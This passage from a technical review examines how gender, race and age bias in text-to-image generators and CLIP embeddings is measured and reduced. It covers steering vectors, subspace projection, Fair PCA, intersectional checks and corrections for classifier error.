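| Zaleska and colleagues | Attention layers | No | No |
| Plitsis and colleagues | Middle-layer activations | No | No |
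| *Embedding Arithmetic* | CLIP's embedding of the whole prompt | No | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoder | CLIP's text encoder | No, but all four tested models have one | Yes |

FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 are transformers that process pieces of text and pieces of the picture together. *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) explains that in FLUX.1, CLIP's summary embedding adjusts the computation throughout the network. *Embedding Arithmetic* changed only that summary and left the detailed text features from T5 untouched, which was enough to change the gender of the person in the picture.

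In *FairFlow*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) steered the image part of the transformers in FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3. To choose the layers, they ran pairs of prompts that differed only in gender or race, copied one layer's output from the second run into the first during the early steps, and measured how much more the first picture resembled the second. Four layers stood out in FLUX.1, and they selected six in Stable Diffusion 3. The measure compares whole pictures, so a layer could also rank highly because it controls the background.

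They then compared two kinds of direction. The first was the difference between the activations for the two prompts. The second was a vector they optimised to make the activations and output for one prompt match those for the other, with a penalty on the vector's length. The table gives the results for gender on Stable Diffusion 3, using 100 occupations with six pictures each. For two genders, the fairness score is twice the share of the less common gender.

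| Direction and layers | Fairness score | Share of the rarer gender | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.113 | 6% | 0.749 |
| Plain difference | 0.090 | 5% | 0.749 |
| Optimised, lowest layers | 0.303 | 15% | 0.749 |
| Optimised, random layers | 0.430 | 22% | 0.749 |
| Optimised, selected layers | 0.597 | 30% | 0.739 |
| Optimised, selected layers, higher strength | 0.621 | 31% | 0.656 |

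The plain difference of means had almost no effect, which casts doubt on the assumption that the generator uses such a direction. Chen and colleagues conclude that optimisation is necessary, but they don't report the plain difference at several strengths, so the vector could have been too weak rather than pointing the wrong way. They trained the optimised vector to change the output, so its success shows that gender can be steered from those layers. It doesn't show whether the generator uses the same direction when it draws a doctor from a neutral prompt.

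Adding a plain difference can work in a transformer. Konovalova and colleagues averaged the differences over 20 pairs of prompts, such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style", and added the result to the text part of FLUX.1. They could add and remove objects and styles this way, with some loss of quality at higher strengths. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025) steered FLUX.1 with features from sparse autoencoders. Neither paper tested gender, so the failure of the plain difference in *FairFlow* could be specific to gender, to the image part of the network or to the strength used.

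Chen and colleagues also found that the text features in Stable Diffusion 3 change during generation. With a neutral prompt, they soon moved closer to the features for the stereotyped gender than to those for the other. Steering only the image part reversed this. An auditor who measures only the text encoder's output in such a transformer therefore misses associations that enter the text features later, from the unfinished picture.

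### Generators with language models as text encoders

Qwen-Image and FLUX.2 use a language model instead of CLIP's text encoder. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) compared four generators of this kind with four older ones and found more demographic skew in the newer group. The two groups also differ in training data and size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the text encoder.

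Park and colleagues found more direct evidence by removing the system prompt, a fixed instruction that the developer places before the user's request. This weakened the association between neutral job prompts and gender in the text embeddings. They also had the language model turn its internal representation back into words, and the demographic attributes in those words matched the generated pictures in 64% of cases. That match is weak evidence that the text determines the picture. If 80% of the texts and 80% of the pictures were male, they would agree on gender in 68% of cases even if they were unrelated. The study also changed only the instructions and did not test steering along a direction.

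Zaleska and colleagues steered gender in SANA, an image generator that uses a 20-block transformer instead of a U-Net and a language model instead of CLIP's text encoder. They trained gender classifiers on its self-attention layers and steered the six layers where gender was easiest to detect. In the published examples, this changed the person's gender and altered the background less than steering all 20 layers did. They report no success rate for SANA, so the examples show that the method can work in such a generator, but not how often.

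## Race, age and combinations of attributes

A gender axis orders the 200 doctors between two groups. Race has several categories with no natural order, so a single line can't rank them meaningfully. Suppose the average embeddings of portraits of white, Black and Asian people form an equilateral triangle. On the line from the white average, at 0, to the Black average, at 1, the Asian average projects to 0.5. A set of 100 white and 100 Black doctors also averages 0.5, so an auditor couldn't use this score to distinguish it from a set of 200 Asian doctors.

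### Skin tone, age and nonbinary people

Skin tone isn't a substitute for race, even though it runs from light to dark. People in the same racial category differ in skin tone, and bright lighting makes anyone's skin look paler in a picture. Tanjim and colleagues edited a portrait with the prompt "Face of a software developer" after removing both gender and race directions from the prompt's CLIP embedding, but the person's original skin tone still did not fully return. Their text-based correction also did little to reduce changes in race in general. The average shift in a classifier's race scores fell from 0.194 to 0.174 for InstructPix2Pix and rose slightly, from 0.109 to 0.112, for StyleCLIP with a generator trained on faces.

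Age is continuous, so an auditor can build an age axis from perceived ages instead of two groups:

a ∝ Σᵢ (tᵢ − t̄)(xᵢ − x̄),

where tᵢ is the perceived age in portrait i, xᵢ is its embedding, and t̄ and x̄ are the averages. This works well only if ageing changes the embedding in roughly the same direction throughout life. Young and middle-aged adults may differ mainly in the shape of the face, and middle-aged and elderly people in wrinkles and grey hair. To check, the auditor can compute one direction from young to middle-aged portraits and another from middle-aged to elderly ones, using different middle-aged portraits for each. If the cosine between the two is low even with many portraits, a single age axis is a poor summary.

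A female–male axis scores every portrait relative to two poles, including portraits of nonbinary people. Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024), in *I don't see myself represented here at all*, generated 50 pictures of "a person of nonbinary gender" with Stable Diffusion 2.1. Their cosine similarities were 0.64 to 0.78 with pictures of women and 0.38 to 0.46 with pictures of men. One of the three nonbinary people they interviewed called the people shown "women-lite". A gender axis could detect this resemblance to women, but it would miss anything that distinguishes the pictures from those of both women and men. Adding a third reference group gives those differences their own direction, but the scores would then describe only how the generator responds to the word "nonbinary".

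### Attribute subspaces

A subspace is the set of all vectors that can be made by adding multiples of a few directions. One direction gives a line through the origin, and two give a plane. For an attribute with k groups whose average embeddings are μ₁ to μₖ, the attribute subspace contains every combination of the differences

μ₂ − μ₁, μ₃ − μ₁, …, μₖ − μ₁.

With k groups there are k − 1 differences, so the subspace has at most k − 1 dimensions. Two genders give a line, three racial groups give a plane, and seven give up to six dimensions.

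To measure a set of portraits, the auditor projects its average embedding onto the subspace and writes the result as a weighted average of the group averages, with weights that add up to 1. In the triangle example, the set of 100 white and 100 Black doctors gets weights of 0.5 for white, 0.5 for Black and 0 for Asian, and the set of 200 Asian doctors gets 0, 0 and 1. As with the calibrated gender score, the weights equal the groups' shares only if the doctors in each group look, on average, like that group's reference portraits.

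*LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear classifier can predict the group better than a fixed guess, as measured by the losses normally used to train such classifiers, if and only if the groups' average embeddings differ. Removing the subspace makes the averages equal, so for two groups it is enough to remove one direction, the difference between their averages. The guarantee covers only the data used to compute the averages, and a classifier with a curved boundary may still predict the group.

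Researchers had earlier extended the gender direction to several groups in word embeddings. In *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019) adapted the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues by replacing pairs of words with larger sets, each containing one word per racial or religious group. They also kept the first few principal components instead of only one. They point out that these components have no clear extremes, whereas a gender direction has a female and a male end.

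### Why editing single coordinates fails

A method called SFID tries to remove an attribute such as gender from an embedding by changing only the coordinates that carry it. It trains a classifier to predict the attribute from the embedding, selects the 100 coordinates most useful for the prediction and replaces their values with averages from pictures the classifier was unsure about.

In *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested SFID's assumptions on CLIP embeddings with 512 coordinates. They used FairFace, a collection of photographs labelled by race, gender and age.

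Zhao and colleagues first checked whether different attributes use different coordinates. Gender and race shared 37 of their top 100 coordinates, gender and age shared 31, and age and race shared 20. They call this overlap severe entanglement, but two random sets of 100 would share about 19.5, so the overlap between age and race is about what chance would produce. The coordinates also changed between datasets. Only 40 of the top 100 for gender in FairFace were also in the top 100 for gender in FACET, a collection of photographs of people in different occupations.

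SFID's most serious problem is that it left most of the gender information in place. After it replaced 100 coordinates, a newly trained linear classifier still predicted gender with 94.0% accuracy, compared with 94.7% before. This is to be expected, because CLIP's training loss uses only dot products, which stay the same if all the image and text embeddings rotate together, so the loss doesn't tie an attribute to particular coordinates.

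Zhao and colleagues' Subspace Projection Debiasing (SPD) removes directions instead. It trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, removes the direction of the classifier's weights from every embedding, and repeats with a new classifier trained on what remains. It then adds the same vector to every embedding, computed from the average of pictures that were hard to classify. This restores a typical value along the removed directions without restoring differences between people. The table shows how accurately a linear classifier could still predict each attribute.

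| Attribute removed | Before | 1 direction | 5 directions | 10 directions | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race (7 groups) | 71.4% | 71.5% | 27.5% | 19.1% | 14.3% |
| Gender (2 groups) | 94.7% | 92.9% | 67.7% | 59.3% | 50% |
| Age (9 groups) | 60.2% | 60.2% | 30.0% | 29.6% | 11.1% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that CLIP spreads each attribute over several directions. For gender, the proof in *LEACE* suggests that SPD may need several directions because it removes classifier weights instead of the difference of means. In the earlier brightness example, the difference of means was (1, 0), but the best classifier used (1, −0.8). Removing the classifier's direction leaves the averages for women and men about 0.47 standard deviations apart, whereas removing (1, 0) makes them equal in one step. The number of directions in the table depends on the method, so an auditor shouldn't report that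 gender "has five dimensions" in CLIP.

Removing more directions also damages other attributes. After SPD removed ten age directions, gender accuracy fell to 55.5%, lower than after it removed ten gender directions. The later directions therefore contain more than the attribute they are named after. Zhao and colleagues used five directions for their practical tests.

| Test | Measure (lower is more balanced) | Original | SFID | SPD |
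|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying occupations with CLIP | Average gap between groups | 11.6 | 10.2 | 9.9 |
| Finding pictures with CLIP | Skew in the top 100 results | 0.172 | 0.074 | 0.070 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Share of the more common gender | 83.3% | 81.6% | 78.7% |
| CoDi, another generator | Share of the more common gender | 84.9% | 82.8% | 81.2% |

In the classification test, accuracy fell from 52.2% to 51.3%. The difference between SFID and SPD in this test is well within sampling error. The published formula for the gap between groups can't have produced the reported figures. It averages the differences in how often CLIP assigns each of 52 occupations to members of two groups, and that average can't exceed 3.8 percentage points. The reported figures presumably compare accuracy within each occupation.

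The image generators improved only modestly. With ten pictures per occupation, a balanced generator would again score about 62%, so SPD removed less than a quarter of Stable Diffusion XL's excess over that baseline. The generation test covered only gender, so it doesn't show whether removing race directions would diversify the pictures by race.

### Fair principal component analysis

Kleindessner, Russell and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning*, add a condition to ordinary PCA. Each component v must have the largest possible variance vᵀCv, subject to

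v · (μⱼ − μ₁) = 0 for every group j.

All the groups then have the same average score on every component. In case A of the invented example, the first component of ordinary PCA was realism and the second was gender. Fair PCA with gender labels would produce only the realism component. A gender axis measures the average difference between genders, while fair PCA removes it, so an auditor could use fair PCA to see what else varies among the portraits.

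To handle several attributes, Kleindessner and colleagues impose all the conditions at once, making the averages the same for women and men and the same across racial groups. With two genders and five racial groups, this removes up to 1 + 4 = 5 dimensions.

*FairImagen* (Fu, Brown and colleagues, 2025) applies Fair PCA to the prompt embeddings of Stable Diffusion 3. It computes the components from prompts that name a group, such as "an Asian man holding a phone", and uses them to project the embeddings of new prompts. It also turns Fair PCA's strict condition into a penalty. As printed, the penalty uses the group averages instead of the differences between them, so the embeddings need centring first. Otherwise the method would also remove what all the prompts have in common.

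Fu and colleagues handle gender and race together by treating each combination, such as "Asian female", as a separate group. With ten combined groups, this method can remove up to nine dimensions instead of five.

One study tested 100 occupations with 12 pictures each. Its fairness score is 1 if all groups are equally common and 0 if only one appears. If the study computed the score separately for each occupation, a balanced generator would average only about 0.77 for gender and 0.70 for race because of chance variation.

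| Method | Gender fairness | Race fairness | Match to prompt | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.16–0.17 | 0.19 | 0.785 | 0.574 |
| FairImagen, gender only | 0.56 | – | 0.771 | 0.541 |
| FairImagen, race only | – | 0.39 | 0.760 | 0.536 |
| FairImagen, both | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.753 | 0.544 |
| Naming the groups in the prompts, both | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.747 | 0.574 |

The prompt-match score is 2.5 times the CLIP similarity between prompt and picture, so correcting both attributes lowers the similarity from 0.314 to 0.301. At CLIP's training temperature of 0.01, this drop would reduce the odds of the right caption against a competing caption whose similarity stayed the same by a factor of about 3.6. Fu and colleagues also saw less consistent backgrounds and styles when they corrected both attributes. For age, which they divided into three groups, fairness rose from 0.17 to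 0.41, while the prompt-match score fell from 0.783 to 0.742.

Writing the groups into the prompts gave fairer results for gender and race. Fu and colleagues treat this as an upper bound because someone has to prepare the prompts for each image.

Fair PCA accounts for only part of FairImagen's improvement, much of which comes from assigning demographic features at random. After the projection, the method adds a random amount of a group's direction back to the prompt, because people in the images otherwise tended to look too neutral. In a separate comparison, gender fairness was 0.455 with this noise but only 0.167 with noise in random directions.

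In another test, combined groups gave a gender fairness of 0.43, compared with 0.23 for stacking, while race fairness was slightly lower (0.33 against 0.35). Preserving more of the prompt can't explain the improvement in gender fairness, because under the strict condition combined groups remove everything that stacking removes and possibly more. A likelier reason is that, with combined groups, the noise points towards a specific combination of race and gender.

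These scores still measure gender and race separately. A set of 100 Black women and 100 white men would be balanced on both but contain no Black men or white women, so an auditor should count every combination. Estimating a small group's share takes many pictures. With 200 portraits, the margin of error for a true share of 5% is about 3 percentage points.

### When a gender axis and a race axis don't add up

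The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the idea of intersectionality. As *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) explains, she argued that discrimination against a Black woman is more than the sum of discrimination by race and by gender. Whether embeddings behave in a similar way is an empirical question. Adding a gender axis to a race axis describes all four groups of Black and white women and men only if

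(Black women − Black men) − (white women − white men) = 0,

where each term is a group's average embedding. If the generator gives Black women different hairstyles, clothes or poses from white women, but doesn't do the same for the men, the result is not zero.

Some combinations of attributes produce results that the separate attributes wouldn't suggest. Dehdashtian and colleagues' results for Indian doctors are one example. In Ghosh and colleagues' study, Stable Diffusion's filter for sexual content blacked out 8 of 50 pictures for "a woman from Venezuela", one of only a handful of prompts that triggered it.

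Sambandham and Schön found that race and gender vectors can be added fairly well in CLIP's text encoder. The sum of a race vector and a gender vector had a cosine above 0.87 with the vector computed from the combined description. For most combinations, the summed vector and the combined-description vector also produced the requested group at rates within 3 percentage points of each other, with "Indian female" among the exceptions. But a cosine of 0.87 means an angle of about 30°, and it probably overstates the agreement because all these vectors include the shared effect of naming any demographic group.

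Even a moderate difference between two groups' gender directions can distort an audit. Suppose the difference between women and men is (1, 0) among white people and (0.6, 0.8) among Black people, and the men of both groups have the same average embedding. If 90% of the reference portraits of each gender show white people, the gender axis is close to (1, 0.08). On the calibrated scale, white women average 1.03 and Black women 0.69. A set of Black doctors with equal numbers of women and men would average 0.34, and an auditor might conclude that about a third were women.

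### Comparing gender directions within racial groups

An auditor can test for this problem by generating women and men of each racial group with otherwise identical prompts, such as "a photo of a Black woman doctor" and "a photo of a Black man doctor". For each racial group r, the gender direction is

aᵣ = (mean embedding of women in r) − (mean embedding of men in r).

If the directions for two groups have a cosine near 1 and similar lengths, one gender axis can serve both.

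Sampling noise lowers the cosine between two estimated gender directions even when the true directions are identical. With the values from the calibration example (a squared gap of 0.04 and a total variance of 0.3), the expected cosine is about 0.77 with 50 portraits per gender in each racial group, and 0.97 with 500. The auditor therefore needs a baseline cosine between directions from two independent sets of portraits of the same racial group. If two sets of portraits of Black women and men give 0.77 and a comparison of Black and white portraits gives 0.75, there is little evidence that the directions differ by race, but a cosine of 0.4 between the racial groups would suggest that they do.

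A second check is to take the axis built from one racial group, apply it to another, and compute how often a woman scores above a man. A high rate shows that the axis orders the portraits correctly, but not that the same scale fits both groups. In the example above, Black women could all score above Black men and still score as less feminine than white women. Calibrating each racial group with its own references fixes this.

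### What removing a direction leaves behind

The within-group comparison also matters after someone has tried to remove gender. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined word embeddings from which Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed the gender direction. "Nurse" was no longer closer to female words than to male ones, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

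They took the 500 words most strongly associated with women before the correction and the 500 most strongly associated with men, then sorted all 1,000 into two clusters without using these labels. The clusters matched the original associations for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the correction. They also trained a classifier with a curved boundary on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested it on another 4,000. It classified 88.9% of them correctly, compared with 98.3% for the original embeddings.

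These words were the easiest cases, and the removed direction came from ten word pairs instead of the words in the test. Removing the difference of means for the test words would have blocked linear classifiers, at least on those words. Still, the result shows that an embedding can score zero along one gender direction and contain gender information.

Gender can remain readable within groups even when women and men have the same overall average. If the first coordinate in case B of the earlier example separated two racial groups instead of paintings and photographs, three quarters of the women would belong to one group and three quarters of the men to the other. The difference between the women's and men's means would be (3, 2), a mixture of race and gender. Removing it would make the two overall averages identical, but within each racial group women and men would still be 1.66 apart, or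 3.3 standard deviations, so a simple threshold would separate almost all of them.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, tested four vision models using 85 pairs of attributes from the CelebA photographs. After they removed one attribute with LEACE, classifiers could still detect it among people who shared the second attribute. Tests on the whole population became more misleading as the association between the two attributes grew stronger.

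They also prove that no method can fully solve the problem while keeping the second attribute linearly readable. Suppose that women and men have the same average embedding within each racial group. If the women are more often Asian than the men, the average for all women still lies closer to the Asian average, so race partly predicts gender. Auditors checking a supposedly gender-free embedding should therefore test it both on the whole set and within each racial group.

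## Bias and error in CLIP as the measuring instrument

CLIP learned from captions that link occupations, looks and gender, so an auditor who scores the 200 doctors with it may mistake CLIP's associations for the generator's. *Interactive Discovery and Exploration of Visual Bias in Generative Text-to-Image Models* (Eschner, Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in ViBEx, a tool that uses CLIP to look for bias in generated pictures. The researchers compared 50 pictures of women with 50 of men, all from Stable Diffusion 3. CLIP matched the men more closely to "doctor" and the women more closely to "nurse", although none of the pictures showed a doctor or a nurse. Stable Diffusion 3 did have this bias when the researchers later generated doctors and nurses, but CLIP could not have detected it from the original pictures.

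CLIP's associations can also make a balanced generator look biased. Suppose the male references average 0.10 and the female references 0.30 when the prompts name no occupation, and CLIP associates white coats with men, which lowers the score of anyone wearing one by 0.04. A set of doctors in white coats, half of them women, then averages 0.16, or 0.3 on the calibrated scale, and the auditor reports a shortage of women that doesn't exist. If the reference prompts named the occupation, the references would wear white coats too and average 0.06 and 0.26, which gives the correct calibrated score of 0.5. This correction works only if the error is the same for every portrait, and it may not be, for example if CLIP relies more on the coat when a mask hides the face.

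### Occupation and gender in CLIP's embeddings

Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024), in *Bias Begets Bias*, argued that biased embeddings cause harm both when a generator uses them to interpret the prompt and when an evaluator uses them to score the picture. They measured how close CLIP's text embeddings for 12 occupations were to those for the same occupations with "male" or "female" added. The table shows seven of the occupations.

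| Occupation | Similarity with "male" added | Similarity with "female" added | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 0.971 | 0.919 | 0.052 |
| Architect | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.033 |
| Doctor | 0.962 | 0.947 | 0.015 |
| Teacher | 0.962 | 0.947 | 0.015 |
| Librarian | 0.962 | 0.951 | 0.011 |
| Receptionist | 0.954 | 0.962 | −0.008 |
| Nurse | 0.951 | 0.973 | −0.022 |

Nine of the 12 occupations lean male, including teacher, although most US teachers are women. The word "female" may change an embedding more than "male" does, so comparing occupations with one another is safer than comparing each with zero. The average difference is 0.018, so "doctor" leans slightly less male than the average occupation.

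The argument about generation starts from a theorem. Let e(b) be the embedding of "nurse" and e(a + b) that of "woman nurse". Assume that a change in the embedding alters the generator's output at each moment by at most L times the size of the change, and that denoising lasts for a time T. Then

TV ≤ √T · L · ‖e(a + b) − e(b)‖.

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 if the two prompts produce the same pictures equally often and 1 if they have no pictures in common. If the embeddings are close enough, nearly all the pictures for "nurse" will therefore resemble those for "woman nurse". Kuchlous and colleagues acknowledge that the embeddings must be extremely close for this to happen. The theorem doesn't cover the usual case, in which "nurse" is only somewhat closer to "woman nurse" than to "man nurse". A generator can still produce balanced pictures in that case, so the theorem doesn't support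 their broader claim that a balanced generator requires an unbiased embedding.

They also trained a small diffusion model on 36,000 synthetic pictures of nurses, philosophers and people with no stated occupation, with equal numbers of women and men in each category. They represented the prompts with the word2vec embeddings that Bolukbasi and colleagues had studied, in which "nurse" is closer to "woman" and "philosopher" is closer to "man". After discarding unclear generated pictures, two reviewers counted 59.6% women among 109 nurses, 44.6% among 130 philosophers and 50.4% among 139 people with no stated occupation. The deviation from 50% is borderline significant for nurses and could easily be chance for philosophers. The 15-point difference between nurses and philosophers is less likely to be chance (p is about 0.02), but it comes from a single trained model.

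To test CLIP as an evaluator, the researchers collected photographs of female and male doctors and nurses from Google Images and used CLIP to score every photograph against both words. Men averaged 0.800 for "doctor" and women 0.780, while men averaged 0.772 for "nurse" and women 0.833. Better photographs of one gender can't explain the reversal, because they would raise that gender's scores for both words. Differences in clothing might explain it, for instance if the women wore more recognisable nurses' uniforms.

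Kuchlous and colleagues state that a generator drawing only male doctors and female nurses would get a CLIP score over 5% higher than a balanced one. By their own figures, the gap is 2.5%, and it reaches 5% only against a generator that draws female doctors and male nurses. Even so, a developer who chose between generators by CLIP score would have a small incentive to prefer the stereotyped one. To correct this, they scored each picture against both "male doctor" and "female doctor" and kept the higher score. The average score then stayed roughly constant as the share of men changed.

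One of their tests is circular. For 146 professions, they compared the male or female lean of CLIP's text embeddings with the share of men in pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1, and found a mild correlation. But they also used CLIP to sort the pictures by gender. If CLIP labels a mechanic whose gender is unclear as a man because of the job, the two measures will agree more than they should.

Later work has weakened the argument about generation more than the one about evaluation. Newer generators rarely depend on CLIP's text encoder alone, and the 2026 experiments with plain word embeddings suggest that the image model does most of the language interpretation. But auditors still use CLIP to score pictures, regardless of which text encoder the generator uses.

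### How much the training data explains

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, traced CLIP's gender associations to its training images and captions. LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million image-caption pairs from the web, and several open versions of CLIP were trained on it. The researchers still had 375.7 million of the pairs. A detection program found 276.8 million people in the images, and the researchers kept the 199.9 million detections that were at least 30 pixels wide and high.

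To label gender, they had three multimodal language models examine 3 million of the detected people. They selected 100,000 examples, mostly ones all three models agreed on, and used them to train a classifier to choose among "female", "male", "mixed" and "unclear". The classifier reached 97.2% accuracy on held-out examples, but these were probably easier than average because the models had agreed on them. It reached 95% and 90% on two collections with human labels.

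The classifier was built from SigLIP, an image–text model similar to CLIP, so it could share some of CLIP's associations. In a check of 648 images, two human annotators and the classifier never disagreed over whether someone was female or male. But when the person was mostly hidden and the annotators had chosen "unclear", the classifier sometimes inferred a gender from clothing, and it would probably make the same mistake with masked doctors.

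About 42% of the labelled people were men and 35% were women. For each of more than 2,000 words for social roles, the researchers found the captions that contained it and computed the share of women in the accompanying images, leaving out images that showed both genders. They then measured CLIP's own association:

d = (average similarity to images of women − average similarity to images of men) / standard deviation.

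The similarities are between the word's text embedding and the image embeddings, and the standard deviation is calculated over all the images. A straight line fitted to the caption data explained 71% of the variance in d when the test images came from LAION-400M, and 57% and 64% with two other collections. Results were similar across 12 versions of CLIP, so auditors should expect largely the same associations if they switch to another version trained on the same data.

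The caption data also predicted the output of image generators. Girrbach and colleagues generated 100 pictures per word with Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4, which were trained on a larger LAION collection, and labelled them with a model other than CLIP. The caption data explained 64% of the variance in the share of women for version 1.1 and 63% for version 1.4. CLIP and these generators therefore learned many of the same associations from similar data, so CLIP's errors will often match the stereotype that the auditor is looking for.

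The researchers describe these figures as 60 to 70% of the gender bias. More precisely, the figures are the share of the variance across words that the line explains. If a generator drew exactly 20 percentage points fewer women for every word than the training images contained, the line would explain 100% of the variance, but the generator would still have added a large bias. The figures also don't prove that the captions caused the associations, although a causal link is plausible because the captions were part of the training data. Curved fits explained only one to three percentage points more.

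### Face models make errors too

A model made for faces can avoid some of CLIP's associations with clothes and backgrounds, but it can make other errors. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) generated 26,400 faces with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 Medium. Each prompt named a gender, one of three racial groups and usually an attribute, such as "happy", "unhappy", "intelligent" or "attractive". The researchers generated 200 faces per combination with each model and cropped them to remove clothing and backgrounds.

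They measured how each attribute related to attractiveness with the score

L = average distance to "unattractive" faces − average distance to "attractive" faces.

They computed L within each gender and racial group, once with CLIP embeddings and once with embeddings from ArcFace, a face-recognition model. Both models placed faces with positive attributes closer to attractive faces and faces with negative attributes closer to unattractive faces. The effects were stronger in CLIP.

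L doesn't measure attractiveness itself, because nobody rated the faces. "Happy" and "attractive" faces may be close just because both are smiling. Zero isn't a neutral point for L either, because if the unattractive faces vary more, their average distance from any other face will be larger, which raises L. The reported significance is also too high, because the tests treat the 40,000 distances between two sets of 200 faces as independent.

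Results from the two embedding models agreed less for faces that Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated from prompts naming no attribute. On a related measure that uses correlations instead of distances, CLIP placed only the women significantly closer to the attractive faces. ArcFace did the same for white and Black men. An auditor who used CLIP alone would have concluded that the generator beautified only women by default.

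Doh and colleagues also tested three gender classifiers. The table shows how often each classifier's label for a face generated by Stable Diffusion 3.5 matched the gender named in the prompt.

| Classifier | Men, no attribute | Women, no attribute | "Unhappy" women |
|---|---|---|---|
| InsightFace | 89.8% | 83.0% | 12.3% |
| DeepFace | 100% | 76.5% | 9.7% |
| FairFace | 100% | 99.8% | at least 88.7% |

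Error rates were also high for some women's faces with other negative attributes. InsightFace recognised only 49.2% of the "unattractive" women as women, and only 1% of the "unhappy" Black women. FairFace identified most of the same faces as women and made almost no errors on men, so the low figures are mainly due to errors by InsightFace and DeepFace, not to the generator failing to draw women.

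Such errors could seriously distort a count. If 100 of the 200 doctors were women, and DeepFace recognised them as women as rarely as it did the "unhappy" ones while classifying every man correctly, it would report about 5% women instead of 50%. A serious doctor's expression is less extreme than the exaggerated frowns that "unhappy" can produce, so the real error would probably be smaller. But an auditor can't assume that a classifier is as accurate on serious faces as on smiling ones.

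### Correcting a count for known errors

If an auditor knows how often a classifier recognises each gender, the count can be corrected. Let w be the share of women it recognises, m the share of men it recognises, and p the true share of women among the portraits. The observed share of women, q, includes the recognised women and the men mislabelled as women:

q = pw + (1 − p)(1 − m).

Solving for p gives

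p = (q − (1 − m)) / (w + m − 1).

Suppose CLIP labels 40 of the 200 doctors as women, so q is 20%. If it correctly labels 90% of women and 98% of men, the true share of women is (0.20 − 0.02)/0.88, or about 20.5%. The two kinds of error almost cancel because the lower error rate for men applies to many more doctors. If it correctly labels only 70% of women and still 98% of men, the true share is 0.18/0.68, or about 26.5%, which is 53 women instead of 40.

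*On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, 2023) tests a correction that uses the same model of classifier errors. People labeled about 9,000 images from each of two face generators and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion. One classifier with about 97% accuracy misestimated the share of one gender by 4.98% of its true value, and the correction reduced this error to 0.62%. For the Stable Diffusion prompt where CLIP's error was largest, the correction reduced it from 9.14% to 0.05%.

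Teo and colleagues measured CLIP's error rates on celebrity photographs and applied them to images made with prompts beginning "A photo with the face of". The test succeeded, but error rates from photographs may not be right for paintings or masked doctors. Portraits generated from prompts that name a gender are a convenient alternative, but they may look more typically female or male than portraits from neutral prompts. Testing on them would then overstate the classifier's accuracy on the neutral-prompt images.

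The correction also increases the margin of error. For 40 women among 200 portraits, the margin is 5.5 percentage points before correction. Dividing by w + m − 1 raises it to 6.3 points in the first example and 8.2 in the second. Uncertainty about the error rates widens it further. If the 70% figure came from 50 hand-labelled women, its 95% interval would be about 57% to 83%. That alone means the corrected share could be anywhere from 22% to 33%. A corrected share below zero means that the assumed rates don't fit the portraits or that the sample is too small.

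### Checking the scores against other evidence

For 200 portraits, people can label every picture, and the auditor doesn't need the correction. In a larger audit, they can label random samples of the portraits that CLIP called women and of those it called men. Suppose that 92.5% of the first sample and 10% of the second are women. If CLIP called 20% of all the portraits women, the estimated true share is

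0.20 × 0.925 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 26.5%.

This method doesn't rely on error rates from another collection. Labellers should be able to choose "unclear", and they shouldn't see the prompt, because if it mentions a doctor, they may also assume that a masked figure is a man. Race labels need more caution. In Girrbach and colleagues' check, the two annotators agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.654, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) only slightly more than they agreed with the classifier on average (0.638).

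A second model is most useful if it was trained on different data and for a different purpose. Eschner and colleagues had experts use ViBEx to find possible gender biases, then generated 50 new pictures for each concept they could check with the FairFace classifier. The FairFace results did not confirm most of the tendencies towards women that had come from comparing existing pictures of women and men.

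CLIP could still be right despite this mismatch, because the two tests measured different things. CLIP measured whether pictures of women looked more "young" than pictures of men, while FairFace measured whether pictures of a "young" person mostly showed women. Suppose women make up 10% of a generator's pictures of people in general but 40% of its pictures of young people. The generator associates youth with women, yet most of the young people it draws are men. Eschner and colleagues attribute the mismatch mainly to Stable Diffusion 3's general tendency to draw men. An auditor comparing two labeling models should have both label the same portraits.

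Ding and colleagues compared GLEaN, their method for presenting bias to the public as composite portraits, with a conventional data table. For the table, they labelled gender with CLIP because they expected it to handle different image styles better than DeepFace. They averaged each picture's similarity to four descriptions of men and four of women, then chose the gender with the higher average. Doh and colleagues' results give some reason to avoid DeepFace, but neither study compared DeepFace's accuracy with CLIP's on the same generated pictures. Ding and colleagues also call the face program OpenFace in their main text and DeepFace in their supplement, which makes the comparison harder to repeat.

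Error rates can also differ by style and by racial group. Suppose that CLIP labels 20% of both the photographs and the paintings as women, but recognises 90% of the women in photographs and only 70% of those in paintings. If it recognises 98% of the men in both, the corrected shares of women are 20.5% for photographs and 26.5% for paintings, even though the labelled shares are equal. The auditor should therefore correct each group separately before combining them.

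CLIP can make less obvious errors with race, which correcting for gender alone would not reveal. When Eschner and colleagues tested "black person" on pictures that showed no dark-skinned people, the best match was a silhouette. On a gender-balanced set of real photographs, CLIP also matched "male" slightly more closely to white people than to Latino people.

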